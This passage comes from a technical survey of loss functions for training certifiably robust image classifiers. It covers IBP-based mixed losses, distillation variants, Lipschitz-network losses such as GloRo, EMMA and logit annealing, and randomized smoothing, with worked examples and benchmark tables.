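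Because of these differences, an α that works well in one loss can be a poor choice in another. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, De Palma and colleagues chose 0.004 for MTL-IBP, 0.01 for CC-IBP and 0.095 for Exp-IBP.

### A low mixed loss is not a certificate

For α below 1, a mixed loss is not necessarily an upper bound on the worst-case loss. It can be lower if the attack missed the worst point, or if that point lies outside SABR's small box.

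The earlier one-coordinate example shows how this can hide an error. The margin attack ends at x = 1, where the true class leads A by 0.2 and B by 2.5, and misses the error at x = −1, where B is ahead by 0.5. The logits are linear, so IBP gives the exact lower bounds on the true class's leads, 0.2 over A and −0.5 over B. With α = 0.1, CC-IBP mixes these bounds with the leads at x = 1 to get 0.2 and 2.2. SABR's box runs from 0.8 to 1 and gives the same two values. Both methods therefore report positive leads and a loss of 0.657, which is below ln 2, even though the input isn't robust.

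MTL-IBP gives a valid bound, though rarely a useful one. By the same argument as for Gowal and colleagues' mixture, the robust error is at most the average MTL-IBP loss divided by α × ln 2. With α = 0.004, the average loss would have to be below 0.0028 before the bound on robust error fell below 100%. The other three losses give no such bound at a fixed α below 1, because a very good result at the attack's point, or a small box in a safe part of the ball, can keep them low however large the verified loss is.

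The trained network therefore needs separate verification, and IBP may be far too weak for this even though it supplied the bounds during training. De Palma and colleagues tried three levels of verification on their CC-IBP networks, allowing branch and bound up to 30 minutes per image:

| Dataset, epsilon and α | IBP alone | IBP and CROWN | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, α = 0.01 | 0.00% | 52.37% | 63.78% |
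| CIFAR-10, 8/255, α = 0.5 | 34.02% | 34.02% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255, α = 0.01 | 0.05% | 23.58% | 26.39% |

With α = 0.01, IBP can't certify any test images on the trained network, but the small weight on the IBP bounds during training still made the network simple enough for branch and bound to certify almost two thirds of them. With α = 0.5, the IBP bounds are tight enough that the stronger verifiers add little.

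### How accuracy changes with α

As α increases, clean accuracy falls steadily. The accuracy that IBP alone can certify usually rises, although De Palma and colleagues found exceptions for MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP at 8/255. Attacked accuracy and the accuracy certified by branch and bound depend more on the setting, and either can rise and then fall.

Certified accuracy can fall for two reasons. If α is too low, the network may resist attacks but be too hard to verify within the time limit. If α is too high, the network is easy to verify but misclassifies more inputs, and no verifier can certify those.

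*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) reports both effects with a related loss on TinyImageNet. As α decreased from 0.05 to 0.0005, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

The best α depends on epsilon and on the verifier. On CIFAR-10, De Palma and colleagues found the best compromises with α near 0.5 for epsilon = 8/255 and with much smaller α for 2/255. Larger perturbations leave more ReLUs unstable, which makes branch and bound less effective, so training has to make the network easier to verify, and this requires a larger α. A larger α is also better when only a fast verifier is practical, for the same reason. Exp-IBP was very sensitive to α at 2/255, where only a narrow range around 0.1 worked well.

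#### Getting close to the worst-case loss

A natural way to choose α is to make the training loss as close as possible to the worst-case loss. De Palma and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images held out from training. They couldn't compute the worst-case loss exactly, so they used an upper bound from running branch and bound for 15 seconds on each logit difference, for 100 images. They then compared the α whose training loss was closest to this bound with the α that gave the lowest sum of the clean loss and the bound. The table gives the clean and certified accuracies on the test set after retraining with each choice.

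| Epsilon and loss | α with the lowest sum | α with the closest match |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255, CC-IBP | 0.01: 79.95%, 63.70% | 0.003: 81.93%, 61.12% |
| 2/255, MTL-IBP | 0.007: 79.26%, 63.33% | 0.003: 79.86%, 62.43% |
| 2/255, SABR | 0.01: 79.69%, 63.33% | 0.003: 81.48%, 60.01% |
| 8/255, CC-IBP | 0.5: 53.62%, 35.11% | 0.7: 51.45%, 35.29% |
| 8/255, MTL-IBP | 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% | 0.3: 57.15%, 33.84% |
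| 8/255, SABR | 0.4: 57.23%, 33.47% | 0.7: 51.95%, 35.01% |

At a perturbation radius of 2/255, the closest approximation of the worst-case loss gave higher clean accuracy and lower certified accuracy. At 8/255, it gave lower clean accuracy and higher certified accuracy for CC-IBP and SABR, and made no difference for MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues conclude that a better approximation of the worst-case loss doesn't necessarily give a better network.

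The results support that, but they don't show that a close match is a bad choice. In five of the six rows, neither value of α gives a network that is better on both clean and certified accuracy. The preference for the middle column comes from adding the two accuracies, which gives them equal weight. By that measure, the closest match loses 0.3 to 1.5 points at 2/255, and 2.0 to 3.7 points for CC-IBP and SABR at 8/255. A user who cares mainly about certified accuracy at 8/255 would pick the right-hand column.

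### The attack inside the loss

The attack is essential at small epsilon. De Palma and colleagues trained CC-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 with different attacks and with no attack. In the runs with no attack, they used the leads at the original input and gave the bounds more weight to compensate.

| Epsilon | Attack during training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
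| 2/255 | None | 82.12% | 38.80% | 2.6 hours |
| 2/255 | One FGSM step | 80.22% | 62.94% | 3.0 hours |
| 2/255 | Eight PGD steps | 80.09% | 63.78% | 4.9 hours |
| 8/255 | None | 57.95% | 33.21% | 4.1 hours |
| 8/255 | One FGSM step | 53.71% | 35.27% | 4.8 hours |
| 8/255 | Eight PGD steps | 53.12% | 35.17% | 7.8 hours |

Adding a single-step attack raised certified accuracy by 24 points at 2/255. Using eight steps instead of one gained less than another point there, and at 8/255 the single step did slightly better. De Palma and colleagues did not see the collapse that can occur when training against FGSM alone, and suggest that the IBP bounds in the loss prevent it.

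For the 2/255 experiments, the attack searched a ball of radius 4.2/255, more than twice the radius that the network had to withstand, while the IBP bounds for CC-IBP, MTL-IBP and Exp-IBP still covered 2/255. De Palma and colleagues enlarged the attack's ball to give the attack more influence, because the original SABR achieved a similar effect by artificially shrinking its intervals. But their proofs that the losses are expressive assume that the attack's point lies inside the 2/255 ball. If it lies outside, a_k could in principle be lower than l_k, and the loss could then fall as α rises. Even at α = 0, the loss may exceed the worst-case loss in the 2/255 ball.

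When De Palma and colleagues tuned SABR at this setting, they used the larger radius for the whole loss, so the small box could lie well outside the ball that the verifier later checked. SABR still achieved a better compromise than the original SABR paper reported. De Palma and colleagues take this as a sign that SABR works because it is expressive, rather than because its box contains the worst point. The claim about expressivity is doubtful, since this version of the loss doesn't strictly meet the definition at 2/255 either. The result is better evidence that a trainer needs to be able to adjust the balance between attack and bounds.

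### CC-Dist and the teacher's features

Two methods from 2026 add a second network to the mixture. In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. De Palma uses the adversarially trained networks described earlier as teachers. The student has the same architecture as its teacher and should gain some of the teacher's accuracy while remaining verifiable.

CC-Dist compares the features of the two networks, meaning the values that enter the final linear layer. Let t_i be the teacher's i-th feature at the original input. Ideally, the student's features would stay close to t_i at every point in the ball, but the largest distance over the ball is as hard to compute as the worst-case loss. CC-Dist therefore mixes an attack with bounds here too. For each feature, it computes two values:

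- low_i = (1 − α) × (the student's feature at the attack's point) + α × (its lower IBP limit)
- high_i = (1 − α) × (the student's feature at the attack's point) + α × (its upper IBP limit)

The training loss is then

L_CC + β × Σ max((low_i − t_i)², (high_i − t_i)²), summing over all features

De Palma sets β to 5 divided by the number of features. At α = 0, the sum is the squared distance between the student's features at the attack's point and the teacher's features at the original input. At α = 1, it is an upper bound on the largest such distance over the ball. The sum never decreases as α increases from 0 to 1, so the distillation term has the same structure as an expressive loss.

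In the running example, the features h1 and h2 are 1 and 0 at the attack's point, and their IBP limits are 1 to 3 and 0 to 1. With α = 0.5, the mixed ranges are 1 to 2 for h1 and 0 to 0.5 for h2. If the teacher's features are 2 and 0, the sum is 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, compared with 1 at α = 0 and 2 at α = 1. The lowest margin that the mixed ranges allow is 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which equals the mixed margin in CC-IBP. De Palma proves that these two margins are always equal when the last layer is linear and both terms use the same α, so the two parts of the loss act on the same quantities.

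This table shows the effect of adding distillation to CC-IBP, averaged over six training runs:

| Dataset and epsilon | Loss | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CC-IBP | 79.83% | 69.03% | 63.51% |
| | CC-Dist | 81.59% | 70.62% | 64.43% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CC-IBP | 54.13% | 36.06% | 34.89% |
| | CC-Dist | 55.18% | 36.40% | 35.05% |
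| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 41.31% | 30.00% | 26.45% |
| | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 32.30% | 27.61% |
| ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, 1/255 | CC-IBP | 26.41% | 16.75% | 13.56% |
| | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 18.35% | 14.12% |

Clean and certified accuracy usually trade off against each other, so raising both is a real improvement. Except at 8/255, the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap for any of the three measures. At 8/255, only the gain in clean accuracy is clear. The teacher still has a large advantage, especially at 8/255, where one student had 55.13% clean accuracy and its teacher had 78.16%.

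Mixing features may matter less than having a robust teacher. At 2/255, matching the teacher's features only at the original input worked about as well as the full CC-Dist term. Teachers without adversarial training gave worse results.

### AD-CERT and the teacher's probabilities

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares output probabilities instead of features. Its loss is

(1 − α) × KL(p_teacher(x) ‖ p_student(x')) + α × L_ver

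where x is the original input and x' is the point that an attack on the student found. The divergence KL, also used in TRADES, is zero when the student gives the same probabilities under attack as the teacher gives without one. The second term is the ordinary verified loss from IBP, and the teacher plays no part in it. AD-CERT is thus MTL-IBP with the adversarial loss replaced by a comparison with the teacher.

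Training with cross-entropy keeps pushing the true class's logit further above the others without limit. AD-CERT replaces the adversarial loss with a first term whose derivative with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's, which reaches zero when the two agree. If the teacher gives the true class 0.8 and a single rival 0.2, the student's ideal logit for the true class is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.386 above the rival's. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP, but they don't measure smoothness directly.

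In the running example, suppose the teacher gives A a probability of 0.8 at (1, 1). The student gives A 0.646 at the attack's point, so the divergence is 0.057. With α = 0.5, the AD-CERT loss is (0.057 + 0.913)/2 = 0.485.

The student has to be trained on attacked inputs. In an experiment without IBP bounds, Melis and colleagues trained students on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 to match a teacher with 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack. A student trained to match the teacher only on original inputs reached 30.72% under AutoAttack, compared with 73.62% for one trained to match it at attacked points. When the bounds are included, the teacher's robustness matters less. At 8/255, replacing the robust teacher with one that had only ordinary training lowered certified accuracy by about half a percentage point.

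For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, Melis and colleagues report 79.21% clean accuracy and 65.08% certified accuracy. That is slightly more certified accuracy than CC-Dist and over two points less clean accuracy. (Another table in the same paper gives 65.20% for what seems to be the same network, so differences of a tenth of a point mean little.)

### Whether a loss must be strictly expressive

AD-CERT isn't an expressive loss, because at α = 0 it equals the divergence from the teacher, not the adversarial loss, and this divergence isn't a lower bound on the worst-case loss. Suppose there are two classes, the teacher gives each a probability of 0.5, and the student's margin is 5 throughout the ball. The worst-case loss is then 0.007, but the divergence is 1.814. If the IBP bound is also tight, the AD-CERT loss falls as α rises.

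De Palma and colleagues argue that expressivity is essential for the best results. Melis and colleagues reply that losses that use distillation may not benefit from a strict connection to it. When they trained CC-Dist with AD-CERT's settings, AD-CERT certified 5.4 points more at 2/255. However, CC-Dist reached only 59.80% in that run, far below its average of 64.43% in De Palma's experiments. This drop accounts for most of the gap, and CC-Dist may have needed a different teacher or different settings. CC-Dist also differs from AD-CERT in several ways besides expressivity, so even a fair comparison wouldn't show that expressivity caused a gap between them.

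MTL-IBP is a better comparison because it shares AD-CERT's verified term and differs mainly in the attack term. At 2/255, AD-CERT reached a certified accuracy of 65.08%, and MTL-IBP trained with the same software reached 64.41%, based on one network each. At 8/255, Melis and colleagues trained each method three times and got 35.78 ± 0.15% for AD-CERT and 35.05 ± 0.90% for MTL-IBP. These results show no loss in certified accuracy from giving up the strict lower bound, but a gain is less certain.

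The verified loss seems harder to do without as an end of the mixture. IBP-R, an older method, adds a penalty for unstable ReLUs to the adversarial loss, and no weight on that penalty turns the total into the verified loss. In De Palma's experiments on TinyImageNet, IBP-R reached 25.95% certified accuracy, close to CC-IBP's 26.45%. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 it reached 60.84%, almost three points behind CC-IBP, and De Palma left it out of his distillation experiments at 8/255 because its results there were much worse.

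Together, these results support a weaker claim than either paper makes. A loss seems to need some exposure to attacks, a verified term and a weight that can be tuned over a wide range. Its attack term doesn't have to be an exact lower bound on the worst-case loss, and it wasn't one in De Palma and colleagues' own experiments at 2/255.

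## Losses for networks with a bounded Lipschitz constant

A network's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which the network can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is known, the margin at one image is enough to guarantee the prediction at every point nearby, without a separate verifier to search the ball around the image. Computing this certificate takes one ordinary pass through the network. Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, could certify all 50,000 ImageNet validation images in less than a minute. But training has to keep the constant small, which changes how the loss behaves.

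### From a margin to a radius

Suppose the logits, taken together as a vector, have Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm. Moving the input by a distance r then moves that vector by at most L × r. The difference z_y − z_k falls fastest when the true class's logit drops and class k's rises by the same amount s. The vector then moves by √2 × s and the difference by 2 × s, which is √2 times as far. So

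z_y(x') − z_k(x') ≥ z_y(x) − z_k(x) − √2 × L × r

for every class k, and the margin m stays positive as long as r is below

certified radius = m / (√2 × L)

Papers usually report results at l2 radii of 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255. With L = 1, certifying these radii requires margins of 0.200, 0.399 and 0.599. The radii are small. A change of l2 length 36/255, spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image, moves each coordinate by only 0.65/255. In the l-infinity norm, each logit can move by L × r, so the required margin is 2 × L × r instead of √2 × L × r.

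Nobody knows a fast way to compute the exact Lipschitz constant of an arbitrary network, so researchers bound it by multiplying the constants of its layers. Under the l-infinity norm, the constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row. In the running example, this is 2 for the first layer and 2 for the final step h1 − h2, while the ReLUs have a constant of 1. The product is 4, so the clean margin of 1.6 gives a radius of 1.6/4 = 0.4, which is too small to certify the ball of radius 0.5.

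The margin's exact Lipschitz constant is 2, because the absolute values of its gradient's entries never sum to more than 2. The gradient is (0, 2) when both units are on, (1, 1) when only the first is on, (−1, 1) when only the second is on, and zero when neither is. The certified radius is therefore 0.8, and it can't be larger because the margin is zero at (0.2, 0.2). The product is too high because it allows h1 to fall and h2 to rise at their maximum rates at the same time, as IBP also does.

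In the l2 norm the product is exact for this network. The first layer stretches every vector by √2, because its two rows are perpendicular and equally long, and the final step contributes another factor of √2. The product is therefore 2 and the radius is 0.8, which is the exact distance to the nearest tie, at (1, 0.2). For this reason, many Lipschitz networks use orthogonal layers, which preserve the length of every vector, and an activation that sorts pairs of values instead of cutting some off.

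The certificates can still be loose. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRONet, a network built largely from orthogonal layers. On CIFAR-10, a medium-sized version had 69.9% certified accuracy and 76.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at a radius of 36/255. At 108/255, the figures were 40.4% and 62.6%. A loss might therefore raise certified accuracy by making the margin grow faster away from the decision boundary, without moving the boundary.

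### When the logits cannot grow

An ordinary network can lower its cross-entropy on correctly classified images by multiplying every logit by ten. This also multiplies its Lipschitz constant L by ten, so the certified radius doesn't change. Fixing L prevents this rescaling.

The distance between images then limits how low the loss can go. If two images of different classes are a distance d apart, their margins can sum to at most √2 × d, because the first class's lead over the second has to fall by at least that sum between one image and the other. For d = 1, the average margin is at most 0.707 and the average cross-entropy is at least 0.40, even if the network classifies both images correctly.

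Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) prove in *Pay attention to your loss* that the cross-entropy of a 1-Lipschitz classifier has a nonzero minimum, and point out that the classifier that reaches it may not be the most accurate. They blame the default temperature for part of these networks' reputation for poor accuracy.

The temperature T divides the logits before the softmax. (Béthune and colleagues use a multiplier instead, so their high values correspond to low values of T.) Prach and Lampert combined it in 2022 with an offset ξ, subtracted from the true class's logit. Writing d_k for the true class's lead over class k, the loss is

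L_off = T × ln(1 + Σ exp(−(d_k − ξ)/T)), summing over all k other than y

Its gradient has the usual cross-entropy weights, with the probabilities computed after the shift and the division.

At a high temperature T, the loss pushes all margins up almost equally, but as T falls it concentrates on errors and near-errors. With two classes and no offset, the weight on an image with margin m is 1/(1 + exp(m/T)). At T = 1, an image with a margin of −0.1 gets a weight of 0.525 and one with a margin of 0.6 gets 0.354, although the second is already certified at 108/255. At T = 0.05, the weights are 0.881 and less than 0.00001.

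Béthune and colleagues show that in the limit of high temperature, minimising cross-entropy maximises the average margin. This can be a bad goal, because they construct non-overlapping classes on which the resulting classifier is wrong almost half the time. A small convolutional network reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the temperature, or the margin of a hinge loss, was tuned.

With the offset, any lead below ξ counts as an error. When ξ = √2 × L × ε and T = 1, L_off equals the verified loss computed with Lipschitz bounds on the logit differences. As T approaches zero, L_off becomes the hinge loss, max(0, ξ − m). At any temperature, an image without a certificate at ε has a loss of at least T × ln 2, so the share of uncertified images is at most the average loss divided by T × ln 2.

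Prach and Lampert's largest network, trained with a loss that strongly favors large margins, had 71.6% clean accuracy and 49.0% certified accuracy at radius 108/255 on CIFAR-10. The larger BRONet, trained with its own loss, had 81.6% and 42.5%. The two networks also use different layers, so the loss may explain only part of the difference.

### Five losses and their gradients

**Lipschitz-margin training**, which Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama proposed in 2018, adds √2 × L × ε to the logit of every class except the true one, then applies cross-entropy. This is the verified loss just described, except that L is computed from the weights and changes during training. The derivative of the loss with respect to L is √2 × ε × (1 − p_y), where p_y is the true class's adjusted probability, so training also lowers L, most strongly on images where p_y is low.

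**GloRo networks**, from Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), have an extra output that means "not certified". Let c_k be the Lipschitz constant of the lead over class k. It comes from the difference between the two classes' weights in the last layer, so it is never larger than √2 × L when both use the same constants for the earlier layers. For a correctly classified image, the extra logit is the largest value of z_k + ε × c_k over the rivals, and the loss is

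L_GloRo = ln(1 + Σ exp(−d_k) + exp(−min(d_k − ε × c_k)))

The network certifies its prediction when the extra class doesn't have the highest score. The gradient puts weight p_k on each rival, as usual, and adds all of the extra class's probability to the rival that comes closest to overtaking. It also puts ε times that probability on that rival's constant c_k, which pushes c_k down.

**Certificate regularisation**, which Singla, Singla and Feizi used in 2022, subtracts a reward from the ordinary cross-entropy:

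L_CR = ln(1 + Σ exp(−d_k)) − γ × max(m, 0)

On a correctly classified image, this subtracts γ from the true class's weight and adds γ to the runner-up's, however large the margin is. It adds nothing on a misclassified image.

**EMMA** (short for "efficient margin maximization") comes from Hu and colleagues. It raises every rival's logit, but by no more than the current lead:

L_EMMA = ln(1 + Σ exp(−(d_k − e_k × c_k))), where e_k is d_k/c_k, limited to the range from 0 to ε

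If a rival is ahead, e_k is zero and the loss is plain cross-entropy for that rival. If the true class leads but not by enough for a certificate, e_k takes the value that makes the adjusted logits tie. If the lead is large enough, e_k equals ε. The derivatives of the loss with respect to the logits are the same as in ordinary cross-entropy, and the derivative with respect to c_k is e_k × p_k. The program must treat e_k as a constant when it differentiates, because otherwise the rival's logit cancels out of the loss when the adjusted logits tie.

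An uncertified image has at least one adjusted lead of zero or less, so its EMMA loss is at least ln 2. The average EMMA loss divided by ln 2 is therefore an upper bound on the share of uncertified images. This holds even though EMMA isn't an upper bound on the worst-case loss, since it often adds less than ε × c_k.

**Logit annealing**, the loss of Lai and colleagues, multiplies the loss with temperature and offset by a factor that shrinks as the true class's probability grows:

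L_LA = −T × (1 − p_y)^β × ln p_y

Here p_y includes the offset and temperature. The gradient is the usual one multiplied by

(1 − p_y)^β − β × p_y × (1 − p_y)^(β − 1) × ln p_y

With β = 5, the multiplier is 1 at p_y = 0, rises to about 1.4 near p_y = 0.07, and falls to 0.14 at p_y = 0.5. This is meant to stop training from spending effort on images with large margins.

The table compares the losses on one image from a three-class problem. The true class leads its rivals by 0.1 and 0.4, and a certificate at the chosen ε requires a lead of 0.2 over each. The weights are for the logits only, with the Lipschitz constants held fixed.

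| Loss | Value | Weights on true class, nearer rival, further rival |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.946 | −0.612, 0.351, 0.260 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 1.073 | −0.658, 0.378, 0.280 |
| Offset 0.2, T = 0.1 | 0.135 | −0.741, 0.705, 0.035 |
| GloRo | 1.303 | −0.728, 0.546, 0.182 |
| Certificate regularisation, γ = 0.5 | 0.896 | −1.112, 0.851, 0.260 |
| EMMA | 1.036 | −0.645, 0.355, 0.290 |
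| Logit annealing, T = 0.75, ξ = 2, β = 5 | 1.839 | −1.313, 0.786, 0.527 |

GloRo puts three times as much weight on the nearer rival as on the further one, while EMMA's weights are close to even. Hu and colleagues designed EMMA this way because the nearest rival keeps changing during training, so the network may lose progress against one class while it trains against another. In the first 100 epochs of training with GloRo, more than 30% of Tiny-ImageNet images had a different nearest rival from one epoch to the next, compared with about 10% for CIFAR-10.

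### Changing only the loss

Hu and colleagues compared EMMA with a version of the GloRo loss modelled on TRADES, keeping the network the same. On their LiResNet architecture, EMMA raised certified accuracy at a radius of 36/255 from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. This fits their explanation that EMMA helps most when there are many classes. On a plain convolutional network, though, the gains were 0.4, 1.0 and 0.8 points, so the gain was smaller on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, than on CIFAR-100, which has 100.

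Lai and colleagues tested three losses on a small network of ten orthogonal convolutional layers:

| Dataset | Loss | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 77.5% | 62.1% | 44.8% | 29.2% |
| | Logit annealing | 76.9% | 63.4% | 47.2% | 32.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 48.5% | 34.1% | 22.6% | 14.4% |
| | Certificate regularisation | 48.4% | 34.7% | 23.6% | 15.4% |
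| | Logit annealing | 48.6% | 35.4% | 24.5% | 16.1% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Cross-entropy | 38.0% | 26.3% | 17.0% | 10.3% |
| | Certificate regularisation | 38.5% | 27.1% | 17.8% | 11.7% |
| | Logit annealing | 39.4% | 28.1% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Logit annealing beat cross-entropy at every radius, by 1.2 to 3.4 points. Clean accuracy changed little, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where it rose. The lead over certificate regularisation was smaller, between 0 and 1.1 points at 36/255 across 16 comparisons with different widths and types of layer. Lai and colleagues had chosen logit annealing's temperature, offset and β on CIFAR-100 with this small network, so better tuning may account for some of the lead.

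The gains don't always carry over to larger networks. On the medium-sized BRONet for CIFAR-10, logit annealing raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 68.9% to 69.7% but lowered it at 108/255 from 42.7% to 40.7%.

### What is wrong with certificate regularisation

Lai and colleagues make three criticisms of certificate regularisation. The first, which is correct, is that its gradient jumps when an image becomes correctly classified. The jump is in the wrong direction, because it increases the weight on an image that is already right. With two classes and γ = 0.5, an image with a margin of −0.1 gets a weight of 0.525, while one with a margin of 0.1 gets 0.475 + 0.5 = 0.975.

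They also say that the gradient becomes infinite as p_y approaches 1, so that a few confident images dominate the batch, but this is true only of the derivative with respect to p_y. Training passes gradients back through the logits, where the extra weight is always exactly γ. A confident image therefore keeps a constant influence on training, unlike with cross-entropy, but its gradient stays finite.

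The table hardly supports their last complaint, that the network gives up clean accuracy to gain margin, since clean accuracy with certificate regularisation is within half a point of that with cross-entropy. The distribution of radii on CIFAR-100 is better evidence of an imbalance. Certificate regularisation raised the median certified radius from 0.258 to 0.275 and the variance from 0.073 to 0.100, while logit annealing reached a higher median, 0.284, with a variance of 0.080. So much of the effect of certificate regularisation does seem to be on images that already have large radii.

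### Whether limited capacity explains logit annealing

The theoretical case for annealing is that Lipschitz networks have limited capacity, so a trainer should ration it. Lai and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, the average ρ-margin loss (the ramp described earlier) on n training images is at least

error rate on new images − 2R − 3 × √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the losses of a family of networks can match random signs. The paper shows that R is at most L/ρ times the average l2 length of the inputs, and concludes that a small L makes the training loss hard to reduce.

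A calculation for CIFAR-10 doesn't support this claim. An image with every value at 0.5 has length 27.7, so with L = 1 and ρ = 0.2 the limit on R is about 139. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so R can't exceed 1 anyway, and the limit adds no information. Even a tiny R wouldn't prove that the loss must be high. It would only relate the training loss to the error rate on new images, which could be low.

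Béthune and colleagues give direct evidence that bounding a network's Lipschitz constant does not limit what it can classify. Dividing any network's logits by its Lipschitz constant makes the network 1-Lipschitz without changing its predictions. They also trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels, which requires memorising the images.

The distances between images of different classes limit the margins, but a larger margin on one image doesn't have to reduce the margins on all the others. With two classes, the signed distance to the decision boundary is itself a 1-Lipschitz function, and it gives every image the largest certificate that the boundary allows. There is a trade-off between two images' margins only if moving the boundary away from one image brings it closer to the other.

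Real networks may still fall well short of that ideal function, and larger ones do better, which suggests that capacity matters in practice. Lai and colleagues found no training image with a margin above 2.0, even with a larger γ. The cause could be the network, the optimiser or the data.

It is also unclear how much the annealing contributes. On CIFAR-100, raising β from 1 to 7 kept certified accuracy between 35.5% and 35.7% at 36/255 and lowered it from 17.2% to 16.1% at 108/255. Lai and colleagues don't report β = 0, which would remove the annealing but keep the temperature and offset. Since β = 1 already did well, the temperature and offset probably account for most of the gain over cross-entropy, so it makes sense to tune them before testing whether annealing helps.

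### Architecture, data and scale

On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues added their changes to LiResNet one at a time:

| Network | Clean | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 72/255 | Certified, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 47.3% | 35.3% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| With logit annealing | 47.8% | 36.6% | 26.7% | 18.7% |
| And length-preserving pooling | 48.8% | 37.1% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| And new orthogonal layers (BRONet) | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
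| And two million generated images | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

At 36/255, the loss contributed 1.3 points, the two architectural changes together contributed 1, and the extra data contributed 3.1. At 108/255, the loss and the data contributed about equally. The order of the changes could affect these shares, but adding the loss after both architectural changes gave similar gains.

Extra data matters even more on CIFAR-10. Adding four million generated images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy from 69.8% to 78.1% at radius 36/255, though some training settings also changed. With the extra data, logit annealing added nothing at that radius and 1.1 points at 108/255. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy.

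Architecture can also matter more than the loss. A standard residual block computes x + g(x), where g is a small network, and the usual bound on its Lipschitz constant is 1 plus the constant of g. The block reaches that bound only if x and g(x) point in the same direction. LiResNet makes g a single convolution, so the whole block is linear and its constant can be estimated directly. With 12 blocks and the EMMA loss, replacing standard residual blocks with linear ones raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 60.0% to 66.3%. Using EMMA raised LiResNet's accuracy there by 0.1 points.

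*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) trains the largest networks so far, with between one and two billion parameters. Earlier orthogonal layers recompute an orthogonal matrix from unconstrained weights at every pass. In LipNeXt, the optimiser instead moves the matrices within the set of orthogonal matrices, which adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts that move some of the features one position sideways, up or down, because a shift preserves length exactly.

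LipNeXt improved certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks at a radius of 1, which requires a margin of 1.414. Its accuracy kept improving as the network grew, whereas earlier designs had levelled off. The paper attributes these gains to the architecture and the optimiser, so they aren't evidence for any particular loss.

### When the constant is too low

All these certificates depend on L being a true upper bound. GloRo networks estimate each layer's norm by power iteration, which approaches the true value from below. Stopping early gives an L that is too small and a radius that is too large. If the estimate for each of twelve layers is 1% too low, the certified radius is about 13% too large. Brau and colleagues recommend methods that approach the norm from above instead.

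Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable flaws of this kind when they formally verified a certifier for GloRo networks. In one demonstration, the original GloRo code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at an l2 radius of 1.58, but there were more adversarial examples within that distance than there could be if that figure were correct. Low-precision arithmetic, which LipNeXt uses to save computation, is another possible source of error. Before trusting a certified accuracy, an evaluator should therefore recompute the Lipschitz constant at high precision from the final weights, using a method that never underestimates it.

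## Losses for classifiers smoothed with random noise

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without bounding any layer of the network. It runs the network on many noisy copies of the input, counts each output as a vote for a class, and predicts the class with the most votes. The noisy copies of two nearby images overlap heavily, so each class's share of the vote can't differ much between the images. A large enough majority at one image therefore guarantees the same prediction at every image within some l2 distance. The argument uses only the network's outputs, so it applies to networks of any size. However, each certificate takes thousands of runs of the network and holds only with high probability.

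### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start from any base classifier f. The smoothed classifier g(x) is the class that f most often returns for x + δ, where δ adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. Let p_A be the probability of that class. If p_A is above 1/2, g returns the same class at every point within an l2 distance of

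R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. It turns 0.5 into 0, 0.841 into 1 and 0.977 into 2.

The formula for R comes from the worst case. Among base classifiers that return class A with probability p_A at x, the one whose probability of returning A drops most when the input moves a distance r has a flat decision boundary perpendicular to the move. After the move, that classifier returns A with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − r/σ), which is above 1/2 as long as r is below R. Because such a classifier exists, p_A alone can't justify a larger radius.

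*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) derives the same radius from a Lipschitz constant. For any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. Smoothing therefore gives any network the kind of guarantee that Lipschitz networks get from how their layers are built.

In the running example with σ = 0.5, the network returns A for about 94.1% of noisy copies of (1, 1), which gives a radius of 0.78. The nearest point where the unsmoothed network's class scores tie is at distance 0.8.

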